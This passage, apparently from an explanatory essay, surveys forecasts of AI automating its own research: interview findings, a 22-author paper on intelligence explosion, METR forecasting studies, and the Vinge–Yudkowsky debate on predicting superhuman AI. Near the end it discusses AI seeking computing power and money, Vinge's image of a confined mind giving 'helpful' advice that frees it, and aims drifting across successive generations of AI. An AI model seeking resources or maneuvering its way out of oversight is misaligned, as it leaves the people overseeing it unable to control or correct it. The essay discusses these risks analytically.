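The interviews can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted, including ten found through recommendations and personal contacts. Only seven worked at a leading AI company at the time, and nine were academics.

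### Does AI need new ideas to improve itself?

Fifteen interviewees distinguished generating research ideas from carrying them out, and they usually expected generating ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026) makes this objection most forcefully in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He points out that today's systems improve by pursuing objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. Nobody can write down the objective that would have led someone to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He therefore expects that, for the foreseeable future, major improvements in AI that need new ideas will still come from humans.

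Clark agrees that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but doubts it needs to. Researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and make it larger again. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come only occasionally. An AI that could do only the routine work might still build a better successor, though Clark expects it to progress more slowly than one with original ideas.

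If Clark is right about how the field advances, Klainerman's objection doesn't rule out the start of self-improvement. The objection matters more later, if routine improvements run out and no new idea makes easier ones possible.

Klainerman also compares self-improvement to building a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Biologists can make many of the parts, but the parts have to keep one another going, and after seventy years nobody has managed that. The comparison is a good warning against judging a loop by its components. But a half-automated laboratory, unlike a half-built cell, still works, because people do whatever the AI can't. A company can therefore hand over one task at a time and find out which ones are hard to automate.

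### What 22 researchers could agree on

In September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint assessment of whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), defines an explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. That could happen with people still involved, whereas Field and colleagues told their participants that the process eventually needs no people.

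The proposed trigger is the software loop, in which AI does the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. An AI agent uses about half a million tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so this output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is two million to 200 million. The estimate assumes the AI matches experts at AI research and costs no more to run than today's models.

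Such a workforce might still run into falling returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI can't do, and slow steps such as training runs. Chan and colleagues use estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the 90 per cent ranges for the three areas start at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, and the loop could fade in the two areas where returns might be below 1.

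The 22 researchers find the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence about slow steps. They think that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion but is probably getting close. They give no odds. In a news report on the paper, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) stresses that they consider an explosion far from certain. A paper with 22 authors can contain only what all of them accept, so it is better evidence that the mechanism is plausible than that it is likely.

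Chan and colleagues write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but this depends on the trend one chooses. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the length of task that AI completes half the time would reach about five weeks of human work by June 2028 if it doubled every seven months, as it did before 2024. It would reach about nine months if it doubled every four months, and almost four years if it doubled every three months, as it has since 2024.

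### Errors in both directions

Few people have made checkable forecasts of how much AI progress might speed up. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting general events, whether there would be a two-year period before 2029 with as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

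They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods used. Doubling both counts as a fourfold gain. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, tripling the pace would mean a thousandfold gain each year, so the millionfold growth that had taken six years would take two.

The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups then forecast it again, assuming that AI could outdo human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, and the experts' only to 20.5. So the experts thought that AI could become an excellent researcher without tripling the pace. They considered a tripling more likely than not only if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

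METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the estimate covers one company, uses a different measure, and takes 2024 and 2025 as its baseline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about the start of 2027, so the tripling would have to come soon.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13 per cent by June 2022, but a Google model scored 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Models reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

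Forecasts of AI's practical effects, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and few other companies rely on AI as heavily. The developers in METR's trial expected AI to make them faster, but it made them slower.

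These errors are consistent with each other if AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. If so, predictions of faster AI research based on test scores may be too early. But METR's own evaluators expected less acceleration than they found, so discounting every bold forecast doesn't work either.

### Predicting a mind better than ours

Vinge thought forecasting would fail after the step. In a 1983 essay that Klainerman quotes, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". His argument has some merit, since anyone who could work out today what a much better inventor will invent could already invent it.

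Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the black hole metaphor to make a different claim in June 2025, when he wrote that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary from which nothing returns. He meant that the process had begun and there was no going back, while Vinge meant that nobody could see ahead. Altman's claim doesn't imply Vinge's, because an irreversible process can still be predictable.

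The usual reply to Vinge is a chess analogy that Yudkowsky made in 2008. Suppose a beginner plays against the best chess program. If she could predict its every move, she could choose those moves herself and play just as well. She can't, so the moves will surprise her. But she can be almost certain that she will lose, and the stronger the program, the more certain she can be.

She also knows that the program will play at least as well as any strategy she could think of for it, and that it will avoid losing its queen for nothing, because a queen helps with almost any plan. It can't win from a hopeless position, however clever it is. If it started without its queen and both rooks, a good human player would probably beat it.

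Similar predictions are possible for AI that is better than people. It should do at least as well as people do at whatever it is good at and trying to do. It would probably seek computing power and money, which are useful for most purposes. It would also have to wait for slow physical processes. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, and a vaccine, which somebody has to manufacture and give to people one by one. Even if AI designed both equally fast, the vaccine would arrive later.

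Vinge made a prediction of this kind himself. He imagined a person locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice for the guards that would also happen to set him free. Vinge could predict the escape without knowing what the advice would be, but he had to assume that the prisoner wanted to get out.

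The hardest part of forecasting what a superhuman AI will do is knowing its aim. The rules of chess define winning, but a beginner who didn't know that her opponent was trying to lose would make a confident but bad forecast. METR's pilot suggests that people disagree widely about the consequences even when they agree on the speed. When both groups imagined a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, the experts still thought extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, far more likely than the superforecasters did.

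Knowing the first system's aims might not be enough, either. Clark calculates that if a method for passing on the right aims is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation, its cumulative accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500. Someone could then be sure that the five-hundredth system would be better than the first at achieving its aims, and still be badly wrong about what those aims were.
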